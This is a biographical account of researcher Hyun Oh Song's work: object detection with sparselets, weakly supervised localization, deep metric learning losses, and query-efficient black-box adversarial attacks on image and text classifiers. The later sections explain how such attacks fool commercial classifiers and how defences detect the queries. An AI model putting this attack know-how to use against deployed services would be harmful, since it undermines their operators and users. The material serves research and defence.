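# Hyun Oh Song: a professional biography, from computer vision at Berkeley to the Machine Learning Lab at Seoul National University

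## Doctoral work at Berkeley on detecting objects in images, to 2014

Hyun Oh Song is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor of computer science and engineering at Seoul National University. They started in computer vision, completing a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2014. Much of their work since then has involved combinatorial optimization, which means finding the best choice among a finite but usually huge number of options, such as the subsets of a set.

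On their web page, Song lists a B.S. from Hanyang University in South Korea, then five years of graduate study on a fellowship from the Samsung Lee Kun Hee Scholarship Foundation. At Berkeley, Song worked with Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher who had moved there from MIT in 2008, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of Trevor J. Darrell* (2012). Song also worked with Stefanie Jegelka, a specialist in optimization over sets, who remained a coauthor after Song left. Song taught in Berkeley's course on discrete mathematics and probability in 2012 and spent the summer of 2013 as a visiting student at LEAR, a computer vision group at the French research institute INRIA.

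Song's 2014 dissertation was titled *Learning with Parsimony for Large Scale Object Detection and Discovery*. As a PhD candidate, Song gave a talk at the CMU Robotics Institute's VASC Seminar, explaining that parsimony in practice meant running a detector with far less computation and training one with far less human labelling.

### Why each new category cost more

An object detector finds objects of certain kinds in a photograph and draws a box around each. Around 2010, detectors usually worked by applying a classifier, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, to windows of every position and size. The classifier labeled each window, for example as "bicycle" or "not bicycle".

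The leading design was the deformable part model, which Pedro Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and others had developed. It has a coarse "root" filter for the whole object and finer filters for parts such as a wheel. Each filter is a grid of weights. The detector lays it over a summary of the edge directions in a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the corresponding value and adds up the products. A large sum means a good match. A part may sit slightly out of place, but this lowers the overall score. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is.

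This approach worked well for one category, but bicycles, cats and sofas each needed their own filters, and the detector had to slide every filter across the image at many scales. In *Sparselet Models for Efficient Multiclass Object Detection*, Song, Zickler and colleagues (2012) sought to detect hundreds or thousands of categories. On their conference poster, they reported that evaluating filters took 60 to 70% of total computing time, and that even 20 categories required 1,000 to 3,000 filter applications at every pixel.

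### Sparselets

The filters are redundant. A curved edge on a bicycle wheel looks much like one on a motorbike, and the more categories there are, the more such overlap one should expect. So Song and colleagues learned a shared dictionary of small generic filters, which they called sparselets, and rebuilt each original filter as a weighted sum of a few of them:

P ≈ α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + α_K D_K

Here P is an original filter, the D's are the K dictionary entries, and nearly all of the weights α are zero. Sliding a filter over an image is a linear operation, so the result for P is approximately the same weighted sum of the results for the D's. The detector therefore slides each dictionary entry over the image once and stores the results. For each original filter, it then only has to multiply a few stored numbers by their weights and add them.

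Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 filters of 100 weights each. Applying them directly takes 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 multiplications per position. Applying a dictionary of 100 entries, each also with 100 weights, takes 100 × 100 = 10,000. If each filter uses 10 entries, reconstructing all the filter results takes another 1,000 × 10 = 10,000, for a total of 20,000, a fifth of the original. With 10,000 filters, the direct method takes 1,000,000 multiplications and the dictionary method 110,000, since the dictionary does not have to grow. The ratio between the two methods can approach but never exceed 100/10, the filter size divided by the number of entries each filter uses.

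Choosing which dictionary entries should represent a filter is an NP-hard combinatorial problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Song and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm, which means that it takes whichever step helps most at that moment. It repeatedly adds the entry that best matches the unexplained part of the filter and refits the weights, until it reaches the cap on the number of entries. To learn the dictionary, they alternated between choosing entries this way and improving the entries.

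Song, Fritz and colleagues (2012) first proposed the idea as a way to search archives, in a January 2012 technical report titled *Don't Look Back*. If a computer has already processed a large video collection and saved the dictionary results, a user can search for a new kind of object without running a full detector over the whole collection again. The later conference paper tested this on nine categories that were not used to train the dictionary, including sailboats, bread and scissors. With 40 entries per filter, the rebuilt detectors kept about 88 to 93% of the original average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false alarms. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to compress a set of filters, kept 12 to 15% with the same number of components.

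In 2012, Song and colleagues reported that sparselets made detection up to 25 times faster without significant loss of average precision, and up to 35 times faster when the dictionary results already existed. But they were comparing sparselets on a graphics processor with an earlier fast method on an ordinary processor, and they credited the hardware with about half of the overall gain. A year later, in *Discriminatively Activated Sparselets*, Girshick, Song and Darrell (2013) reported a much smaller but still useful gain from a like-for-like comparison. Their method was 3 times faster than the same detector on the same kind of graphics processor, with almost no loss of precision.

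They also acknowledged that precision fell sharply when the first version went a little further and allowed fewer entries per filter. The 2012 method chose its weights to make each rebuilt filter numerically close to the original, but that closeness is only a proxy for the real goal of telling bicycles from everything else. When the approximation is rough, the boundary between the two classes shifts in an uncontrolled way.

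To remedy this, Girshick and colleagues trained the weights for the detection task itself. They kept the dictionary fixed, used the dictionary results as the classifier's input, and adjusted the α's to reduce the detection loss, with a cap on how many could be nonzero. Of the several ways they tried to enforce the cap, the best was to let the old greedy method pick the entries and then retrain only their values. Its advantage grew as the cap tightened. Penalties that push weights towards zero were hard to tune and did worse. In these experiments, 256 sparselets replaced all 4,954 filter pieces of a 20-category detector.

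The same paper extended sparselets from object detection to ordinary image classifiers. The largest measured speedup for these classifiers rose from about 7 times with 102 classes to about 15 times with 257, as expected from the formula for the amount of computation. Girshick and Song shared first authorship. Song, Girshick and colleagues (2015) followed with a journal version, *Generalized Sparselet Models for Real-Time Multiclass Object Recognition*. In the Carnegie Mellon talk, Song gave the system's speed as five frames a second.

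### Training from one-bit labels

Training a detector with sparselets still required people to draw a box around every example of the object in the training photographs, which is slow, expensive and error-prone. In *On learning to localize objects with minimal supervision*, Song, Girshick and colleagues (2014) asked whether a detector could learn from labels that indicate only whether each image contains the object. Two of the coauthors, Julien Mairal and Zaid Harchaoui, were at INRIA.

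The difficulty is circular, because training a detector requires knowing where the objects are, and finding the objects requires a detector. Existing methods guessed the locations, trained a detector on the guesses, used it to guess again, and so on. This loop settles on a solution near its starting point, so a bad first guess tends to go uncorrected. Song and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into the first guess.

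They began with an existing tool that proposes about 2,000 candidate boxes per image. For each box in an image known to contain the object, they found the most similar box in every other image, kept only the closest of these matches, and threw out any from images without the object. If the object is a bicycle, a box around it keeps most of its matches because bicycles appear only in the bicycle images, while a box of plain sky loses many because it has close matches in both kinds of image. They then chose a small set of boxes whose remaining matches together cover the images that contain the object.

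This is where Jegelka's field comes in. Coverage is a submodular function, a function on sets with diminishing returns: an added item gains no more in a larger set than in a smaller set contained in it. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T and v lies outside T,

F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T).

In an example with three boxes, box A matches images 1, 2, 3 and 4, box B matches 1, 2 and 5, and box C matches 3, 4 and 6. B covers three images if it is chosen first, but adds only image 5 if it is chosen after A. If only two boxes can be chosen, the greedy algorithm takes A, which covers the most images, and then B or C, for a total of five images. The best pair is B and C, which covers all six.

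So greedy selection can miss the best answer, but George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This holds when the function is submodular and monotone (adding an item never lowers the value), the empty set has value zero, and the only restriction is a limit on the size of the set.

For the proof, let k be the maximum number of items. At any stage, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the optimum. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items must close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

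Song and colleagues needed a variant that fixes the amount of coverage and seeks the smallest set that reaches it. The 63% bound does not apply to this variant, but Wolsey's later analysis shows that the greedy set is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of matches kept per box. Song and colleagues also let each image count several times, up to a threshold. With a threshold of one, the selection spreads over as many images as possible and may include oddities. A high threshold favours boxes with many matches, even if they all show the object from the same side.

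Song and colleagues then trained a first detector on the chosen boxes and refined it in the usual way, by repeatedly guessing where the objects were and retraining. They also smoothed this process so that several plausible boxes per image could influence each update, instead of only the top one.

They tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object categories. The full method reached a mean average precision of 22.7%. The best earlier result from comparably weak labels was 15.0%, by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues in 2012, and Parthipan Siva and Tao Xiang had reached 13.9% in 2011. The relative gain over the 2012 result was about 50%, though Song had put it nearer 70% in the Carnegie Mellon abstract. Most of the gain came from the greedy selection and a plain classifier, which together scored 20.3%, and the smoothing added only the last half point.

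Song and colleagues described each box with features from a deep neural network, which the older methods didn't have. To make the comparison fairer, they reran a rival selection method from 2012 with the same boxes and features. On a subset of six categories, the rival scored 11.6% and theirs 29.0%. They had reimplemented the rival method themselves, which calls for some caution, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the features. The detectors were still poor in absolute terms, scoring 41.9% on bicycles, 9.1% on people and 0.6% on chairs.

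People were hard to detect partly because the most distinctive box in a picture of a person is often just the face. In *Weakly-supervised Discovery of Visual Pattern Configurations*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2014) looked instead for pairs of parts that recur in the same arrangement, such as a face above a torso, and drew the box around both. To stop the greedy algorithm from choosing near-duplicates, they barred it from picking two boxes whose matches overlapped too much. That rule weakens the guarantee to 1/(Δ + 2) of the best value, where Δ is the largest number of other boxes that any one box rules out, so the bound is very weak when boxes are densely packed. Mean average precision rose from 22.7% to 24.6%, and average precision on people rose from 9.1% to 14.8%.

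### Deep networks take over

By then, researchers in the same group were replacing the deformable part model. In *LSDA* (July 2014), Hoffman, Guadarrama, Girshick, Darrell and colleagues described deep convolutional networks as "clear winners" on benchmarks for classifying objects, in part because they could train on more than 1.2 million labelled images. Girshick, Darrell and two others had already applied the networks to detection with a system called R-CNN, which computes one set of learned features for each candidate box and uses it for all categories. Adding a category therefore takes little more than one extra set of weights applied to those features. Sparselets had been a way to share computation among separately trained filters, which a deep network does by design.

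The research on weak labels was better placed, since it already used R-CNN's features. But Song and colleagues did not use the better version of the network, which was tuned for detection, because the tuning required the hand-drawn boxes they were trying to do without. In December 2014 Hoffman, Pathak and colleagues (2014), again including Darrell, addressed this restriction in *Detector Discovery in the Wild*. They criticised earlier weak-label methods for usually needing a strong initialization and for failing to share deep representations across categories. They trained the representation and the detectors together, drawing on categories that did have boxes.

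## Learning image similarity at Stanford and Google, 2014 to 2017

After the PhD, Song worked with the computer vision researcher Silvio Savarese as a postdoctoral fellow in Stanford's AI laboratory. According to an older version of their web page, Song joined Google Research in Mountain View, California, in July 2016 as a research scientist in Kevin Murphy's machine learning team. They left for Seoul in September 2017.

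At Berkeley, Song had tried to make it easier to add new categories to a detector. Song worked mainly on deep metric learning at Stanford and Google, which does not need a fixed list of categories. An ordinary classifier has a separate output for every class, so it gets slower as classes are added, and it needs a fair number of examples of each. These limits are a problem for an online marketplace, which may have millions of products, a handful of photographs of each, and new listings every day.

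In deep metric learning, a neural network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have embeddings close together and dissimilar items have embeddings further apart. To identify a product in a customer's photograph, a program computes the photograph's embedding and finds the nearest stored embeddings. Adding a product requires computing embeddings for its photographs but not retraining the network.

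### The lifted structured loss

Training adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of images. Two losses were in common use by 2015. The contrastive loss penalizes any distance between two images of the same class, and penalizes two images of different classes only if they are closer than a set margin. The triplet loss compares an "anchor" image with one image of the same class and one of a different class. It penalizes the network unless the anchor is closer to the same-class image than to the other by at least a set margin.

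In *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, Song, Xiang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the contrastive and triplet losses, as people then used them, ignored most of the distances between images in a batch. With a batch of six images, contrastive training forms three pairs and uses 3 distances, while triplet training forms two triplets and uses 2 distances from each, for a total of 4. But six images form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the new loss could use all of them. In a batch of 128 images, the size used in the paper, the contrastive loss uses only 64 of 8,128 distances. Using the rest adds little computation, because comparing two finished embeddings takes much less than running the network on an image. Song and colleagues called the step from the short list of distances to the full table "lifting".

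The loss considers each pair of same-class images, i and j, in turn. In its simplest form, it finds the image of another class that lies nearest to either of them, and penalizes the pair unless i and j are closer to each other than to that intruder by at least the margin α. When Song and colleagues trained on the single nearest intruder, however, the network settled on a poor solution. They replaced the maximum with a smooth function that counts every image of another class but gives the near ones more weight:

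J̃ᵢⱼ = log( Σₖ exp(α − Dᵢₖ) + Σₗ exp(α − Dⱼₗ) ) + Dᵢⱼ

J̃ = (1 / 2|P|) Σ max(0, J̃ᵢⱼ)²

Here D is the distance between two embeddings. The first sum in the upper line runs over all images whose class differs from that of i, and the second runs over all images whose class differs from that of j. Each term in these sums grows as the image from the other class gets closer to i or j. The final term, Dᵢⱼ, grows as the same-class pair moves apart. The lower line drops any pair whose value is negative, squares the remaining values, adds them up and divides by twice the number of same-class pairs, |P|.

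For example, suppose two photographs of one kettle are at distance 0.5, and a photograph of a different kettle is at distance 1.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second. With a margin of 1, the two exponential terms are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 and exp(0.2) ≈ 1.221. Their sum is 2.040, whose logarithm is 0.713. Adding the 0.5 distance between the two photographs of the same kettle gives 1.213. With only one same-class pair, the loss is 1.213² / 2 ≈ 0.74.

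The simple version would give 0.7² / 2 ≈ 0.25 and leave out the distance of 1.2. In the smooth version, each intruding distance's share of the outward push equals its share of the sum. The distance of 0.8 gets 1.221 / 2.040, or about 60%, and the distance of 1.2 gets the other 40%.

Training that pushes an image away from several close intruders at once is also more likely to move it in the right direction. Pushing it away from one randomly chosen image of another class may move it straight into a cluster of a third class.

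Two random images from different classes, such as a kettle and a bicycle, are usually far apart already, so comparing them does little to train the network. Song and colleagues therefore picked a few same-class pairs at random and added images from other classes that the network had placed near them.

### The Online Products dataset

The method was meant for problems with thousands of classes and few images of each, but existing collections were too small to test it on them. Two standard collections were CUB-200-2011, with 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of birds, and Cars196, with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Song and colleagues built a third, Stanford Online Products, by downloading eBay listings and removing duplicates and irrelevant pictures, such as logos and photographs of phone numbers. It has 120,053 images of 22,634 products, or about 5.3 per product. They used 11,318 products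 for training and the other 11,316 for testing, so the test measured how well a network could compare products that were not in its training data.

They measured retrieval with Recall@K, the share of test images that have at least one image of the same class among their K nearest neighbours. For clustering, they used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were classes, then compared the groups with the true classes.

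On all three collections, the lifted loss beat the contrastive and triplet losses in retrieval and clustering at every embedding size from 64 to 512 dimensions. With batches of 128, its Recall@1 was 42.8% on birds and 49.5% on cars. Most retrieval errors on Online Products involved products that differed only in small details.

A side experiment gives some reason to doubt that the number of pairs mattered most. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 images multiplies the available pairs by 16, but it raised Recall@1 only from 42.4% to 42.8% on birds and from 46.9% to 49.5% on cars. Larger batches did make training more stable, as it tended to break down with fewer than about 32 images per batch.

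Song also worked with Ozan Sener, Ashutosh Saxena and Savarese on the 2016 conference paper *Learning Transferrable Representations for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled examples from one setting to train a model for another that has no labels.

### Scoring a whole clustering

At Google, Song returned to the problem with Murphy, Vivek Rathod and Stefanie Jegelka, who was by then at MIT. In *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (Song, Jegelka and colleagues, 2016; published at CVPR in 2017), they argued that losses built from pairs and triplets, including the lifted one, were short-sighted. If images of other classes lie between two halves of a class, their push can outweigh the pull between the halves and keep the class split. The new loss therefore scores a grouping of the entire batch.

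The score comes from the facility location problem, in which a planner chooses where to open a few warehouses so that customers have a short total distance to the nearest one. Here the customers are all the images in the batch, and the warehouses are a chosen subset S of those images, which act as cluster centres:

F(S) = − Σᵢ min_{j∈S} Dᵢⱼ

A score nearer zero means tighter clusters. The loss compares two scores. One is the score of the true grouping, with the best centre for each class. The other belongs to the worst violator, the wrong grouping that scores best once it has received a bonus for being wrong:

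loss = max(0, max_S [F(S) + γ(1 − NMI)] − F_true)

The weight γ sets the size of the bonus. NMI, or normalized mutual information, measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its class. It is the mutual information between the clusters and the classes divided by the square root of the product of their entropies, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the clusters reveal nothing. Because of the bonus, the true grouping has to beat a badly wrong one by a larger margin than it has to beat one that is nearly right.

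In a small invented example, four embeddings lie on a line, with kettle A's two photographs at 0 and 4 and kettle B's at 1 and 5. The true grouping has a distance of 4 within each class, so it scores −8. Grouping 0 with 1 and 4 with 5 scores −2. Each of those clusters contains one photograph of each kettle, so NMI is 0 and, with γ = 1, the bonus is 1. The loss is (−2 + 1) − (−8) = 7. Training reduces it by pulling images towards the centres of their true classes and away from the centres in the wrong grouping. If A's photographs were at 0 and 1 and B's at 4 and 5, the loss would be zero.

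Finding the best set of centres is NP-hard, so Song and colleagues used the greedy algorithm again. They then tried to improve the result by swapping centres for other images in the same cluster, for up to five rounds. The 63% guarantee does not cover the sum of F and the NMI bonus, because only F is submodular. They argued that F was much larger than the bonus during training, so the sum was close enough to submodular for greedy selection to work well.

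They compared the method with the lifted loss and two others. N-pairs, which Kihyuk Sohn had published in 2016, compares each same-class pair with many images of other classes at once. Semi-hard triplets came from FaceNet, Google's face recognition system. For each anchor and its same-class partner, this method picks an image of another class that is further from the anchor than the partner is, but only just. The scores are percentages, for embeddings of 64 numbers:

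| Method | Birds, Recall@1 | Birds, NMI | Cars, Recall@1 | Cars, NMI | Online Products, Recall@1 | Online Products, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-hard triplets | 42.59 | 55.38 | 51.54 | 53.35 | 66.67 | 89.46 |
| Lifted loss | 43.57 | 56.50 | 52.98 | 56.88 | 62.46 | 88.65 |
| N-pairs | 45.37 | 57.24 | 53.90 | 57.79 | 66.41 | 89.37 |
| Facility location | 48.18 | 59.23 | 58.11 | 59.04 | 67.02 | 89.48 |

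The facility location loss came first on every dataset, by a useful margin on birds and cars but by very little on Online Products. The lifted loss did worst on Online Products, more than four points behind a triplet method. A year earlier it had beaten a method that used random triplets, so choosing the triplets better was enough to reverse the order.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Many other losses followed, most with reported gains over their predecessors. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared 13 losses published from 2006 to 2019. They used the same network, embedding size and image processing for every loss, and tuned each one by the same procedure on data separate from the test set. Under these conditions, most of the reported gains disappeared. On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss, published in 2006, had the highest Recall@1,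 at 68.1%. On Online Products it reached 73.1%, compared with 76.2% for the best loss.

Musgrave and colleagues criticized the 2016 comparison, though they did not test either of Song's losses. They thought that some of the very low scores cited for the contrastive and triplet losses came from the lifted-loss paper, which had used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets. It had also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be about 0.1. Later researchers kept citing the low scores instead of testing the older losses properly, which made their own methods look better too.

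This criticism casts doubt on the size of the gain that Song and colleagues reported in 2016. It is less damaging to their main idea, since they had themselves argued that using so few pairs was a mistake. But it also raises the question of whether they needed a new loss to fix that mistake, since the old one does so well with a better implementation.

The facility location results have a different weakness. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) listed the three rival scores on birds as coming from GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, and the facility location score as coming from Inception-BN, a stronger successor. Musgrave and colleagues tested both networks on birds before any metric learning, and Inception-BN scored 51.1% to GoogLeNet's 41.1%. They used larger embeddings, so these figures are not directly comparable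 with those in the table. Still, a ten-point difference between the networks could easily explain facility location's lead of three to six points.

The clustering scores on Online Products are also less informative than they seem. NMI tends to be high whenever there are many classes, and Musgrave and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights scored between 73% and 81% on this collection. Random networks scored only 19% to 24% on birds, so NMI is more informative there.

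Fehérvári and colleagues at Amazon had already re-run both of Song's losses with the same network and embedding size as most of the competing methods. On cars, the facility location loss had the best NMI of 12 methods and the third-best Recall@1, at 73.3%. The lifted loss had the third-lowest Recall@1, at 65.3%, though this was well above its originally published score. On Online Products, the facility location loss came fifth of eight in Recall@1 and sixth in NMI. The team left the lifted loss out of that test because it needed larger batches than they could run.

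They also found the facility location loss slow, complicated and unstable, and judged it "unfit for practical applications". They reported that too many classes in a batch could destabilize training and too few slowed it down. Song and colleagues had tried three ratios of classes to images and seen no significant change in the results. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but an outside team's difficulty in reproducing the method counts against using it.

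Working at the same time as Musgrave and colleagues, Roth, Milbich and colleagues also found, in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020), that the methods performed much more similarly than the literature suggested. They tested a later, generalized version of the lifted loss, which ranked second from last on birds and third from last or lower on cars, but beat the contrastive loss on Online Products, by 75.2% to 73.2%. Scores on that dataset ranged from 67.9% for random triplets to 78.4% for the best method, so the choice of loss and of which images to compare still made some difference in the setting for which Song and colleagues had designed their loss.

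The dataset has lasted better than the loss functions. By 2020 it was one of the three standard benchmarks in the field, and both Musgrave and Roth used it in the studies that questioned earlier results.

Song also released TensorFlow code for the metric learning methods they had worked on at Google, through TensorFlow Addons, a community-maintained library of extensions to Google's machine learning software. TensorFlow's *tfa.losses.lifted_struct_loss* page documents the lifted loss, with the 2016 paper's margin of 1 as the default. In February 2023, TensorFlow (2023) announced that the library's maintainers would stop developing it because it increasingly overlapped with newer Keras libraries. They planned only minimal maintenance until May 2024, and the documentation now marks the library as deprecated.

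## Building the Seoul lab: robustness, training data and decision-making, 2017 to 2023

Song joined Seoul National University as an assistant professor in September 2017 and taught its machine learning course that fall. Song added courses on deep learning and on probability in 2018, and later became an associate professor.

The Machine Learning Lab at Seoul National University, which Song leads, says it aims to develop "principled optimization algorithms to address fundamental challenges in machine learning". Its early work followed on from his time at Google. In *Efficient end-to-end learning for quantizable representations* (2018), Yeonwoo Jeong and Song trained networks to produce short codes along with embeddings, so that a program could look up similar images in a table instead of comparing a new image with every stored one. In 2019 the lab turned to security, studying how easily an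 outsider could fool an image classifier.

### Attacking a classifier through its answers

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. An attacker who has the network's weights can find such changes with the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each colour value in the image. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds a set limit.

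Customers of a commercial image recognition service don't have the model's weights and can only submit images and read the results. An attack under these conditions is called a black-box adversarial attack. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, assumed that the attacker learns the loss for each submitted image, may change each colour value by at most ε, and has a fixed number of queries. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The assumption about the loss matters because attacks that used only the predicted class typically took up to a million queries per image at the time.

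Without the weights, an attacker can estimate a gradient most directly by nudging each colour value up and then down and comparing the losses. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 such values, so a single estimate takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new one after every step. In 2018, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published two methods that need fewer queries. NES changes all the values at once in a random direction, measures the slope along that direction with two queries, and averages over many directions. Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Both methods depend on settings such as the step size, which are hard to choose when the gradient is only a rough estimate.

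Moon and colleagues developed an attack that does not use the gradient. If the loss were linear in the colour values, the best attack would raise each value to its upper limit where the slope is positive and lower it to its lower limit where the slope is negative. Real losses are not linear, but when they ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, most of the resulting changes were at one limit or the other.

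So the attacker only has to decide which values to raise and which to lower. If S is the set of values to raise, the goal is to maximize

F(S) = f(x + ε Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ − ε Σ_{i∉S} eᵢ)

Here x is the original image and eᵢ is a one-unit change in value i alone. The function f is the loss for the correct class in an untargeted attack, and minus the loss for the attacker's target class in a targeted attack.

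To reduce the number of decisions, they grouped the values into square blocks, with separate blocks for red, green and blue. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they began with a 256 × 256 pattern divided into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. That still leaves 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 followed by 57 zeros.

### The local search

The search starts with every block lowered. It measures how much raising each block on its own would increase the loss, raises the best one, and continues until no block offers a gain. Then it lowers any raised block if doing so would increase the loss, since a block that helped early on may do harm after others have changed. Next it splits every block into four and repeats the process, starting from the current choices. It stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out. Most attacks end while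 the blocks are still fairly large.

Measuring every block again after each change would use up the queries quickly. Moon and colleagues therefore used a shortcut called lazy evaluation, which Michel Minoux published in 1978. Suppose blocks A, B and C initially offer gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The algorithm raises A and then measures only B again. If B's gain has fallen to 0.2, it is still larger than C's old gain of 0.1. Under diminishing returns, C's gain cannot have grown, so the algorithm can raise B without measuring C again. The attack also works through the blocks in batches of 64, so it can start changing the image before it has measured all of them.

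The shortcut is strictly valid only if F is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Moon and colleagues gave a two-pixel example in which F is not submodular. The loss is 0.127 with both pixels lowered, 0.693 with one raised and 2.127 with both raised, so raising the second pixel adds more when the first is already raised (1.434) than when it is lowered (0.566).

They argued that the method still works if F is close enough to submodular. Uriel Feige, Vahab Mirrokni and Jan Vondrák had proved a guarantee for submodular functions that are never negative. Once no single change improves the set that a local search has found, either that set or its complement has at least a third of the best possible value. The attack therefore compares the two and keeps the better one. Moon and colleagues extended the result to functions that are only approximately submodular:

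max(F(S), F(V∖S)) ≥ ⅓ (F(C) + ξλ)

V is the set of all blocks and C is the best choice of blocks to raise. The number λ is zero if F is submodular and negative if it is not. Because ξ grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks, even a small departure from submodularity can make the bound useless when there are many blocks.

Even a strong bound would not guarantee a successful attack, because a third of the highest possible loss may be too little to change the predicted class. The bound also assumes that the search continues until no single change helps, but Moon and colleagues saved queries by limiting it to one round of raising and lowering before each split. The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the local search reached slightly higher losses than PGD, even though PGD used the true gradient.

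### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Moon and colleagues compared the attack, which other researchers call Parsimonious, with NES and Bandits. The CIFAR-10 network was a hard target because its developers had trained it on adversarial images. The ImageNet network, Inception v3, had no such training. The query limits were 20,000 on CIFAR-10, 10,000 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 100,000 for targeted ones. For PGD, which had access to the network's weights, the table gives gradient steps instead of queries.

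| Method | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet untargeted, success | ImageNet untargeted, average queries | ImageNet targeted, success | ImageNet targeted, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 80.3% | 1,660 | 99.7% | 16,284 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 94.9% | 1,030 | 92.3% | 26,421 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 98.5% | 722 | 99.9% | 7,485 |
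| PGD (has the weights) | 47.2% | 20 | 99.9% | 20 | 100% | 200 |

Parsimonious outperformed NES and Bandits in every test, and the average query counts understate its advantage, because succeeding on difficult images after many queries raises a method's average. On the CIFAR-10 images where NES succeeded, Parsimonious needed 247 queries on average and Bandits needed 520. Its lead in success rate also grew when Moon and colleagues tightened the limit on changes to the image. With ε at 0.01 of the colour range instead of 0.05, Parsimonious succeeded on 81.3% of ImageNet images and Bandits on 72.4%.

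Two of the comparisons warrant caution. PGD ran for only 20 steps on CIFAR-10, so Parsimonious's narrow win over it doesn't mean that having the weights is useless to an attacker. Bandits' developers supplied settings for the untargeted ImageNet test, but Moon and colleagues had to find their own for the targeted one. Bandits did worse than the older NES in the targeted test, so NES is the better baseline there. Parsimonious still needed less than half as many queries as NES.

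The paper was one of 159 that the International Conference on Machine Learning chose for a long talk in 2019, out of 3,424 submissions.

### Later attacks and defences

Later in 2019, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) outperformed Parsimonious. It also pushed colour values to their limits, but instead of using a fixed grid and greedy search, it changed one square at a time at a random position and kept the change if it helped. On Inception v3, with the same limits, it failed on 0.3% of images and took 197 queries on average, while Parsimonious failed on 1.5% and took 722. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the Parsimonious figures from the Parsimonious paper, so the test images differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in queries.

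Choosing blocks carefully seems to work slightly better than using random squares against models trained to resist attacks, but much worse against ordinary ones. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) tested Parsimonious and Square Attack on 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 1,000 queries. Parsimonious had the higher success rate on 16 models and tied on one, though its lead was always under one percentage point. On an ordinary ResNet-50 network, its success rate was 72.0%, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack.

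Oe and colleagues' attack beat both methods on all 19 models. It replaces the squares with patches that follow the colours in the image, but still sets every change to the upper or lower limit, an idea they credited to Moon and colleagues. That idea has held up better than Parsimonious, the original algorithm. Bandits, the leading method before Parsimonious, has fallen further behind. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), it succeeded in 37% of untargeted runs on five standard networks, compared with 96% for Square Attack.

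Attackers can do better still if they have a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared attacks under different limits on the size of the change, and four methods that combined queries with a surrogate outperformed the rest at every limit.

Defenders can also look for the queries themselves, since an attacker has to submit many slightly different copies of the same image. The detector in *AdvQDet* (2024) compares each new image with earlier ones from all users, so attackers can't evade it by spreading their queries over several accounts. It stopped all seven attacks tested, after an average of 2.66 queries. The same defence would presumably work against Parsimonious, which usually needs hundreds of queries.

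### Text, a defence and red teaming

The 2019 method does not apply directly to text, because an attacker cannot raise or lower a word by ε and must replace it with another. Earlier attacks on text mostly chose in advance which positions to change and then proceeded greedily, so a poor initial choice limited the result. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) instead used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions to choose the next query.

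Their model updated its estimate of which positions mattered as the attack went on. To keep the computation manageable for long sequences, they divided the text into blocks and fitted the model to only some of the past queries. After an attack succeeded, they looked for a version with fewer changes. On classifiers of text and proteins (sequences of amino acids), the attack succeeded more often than the previous best methods while using fewer queries and changing less of the input.

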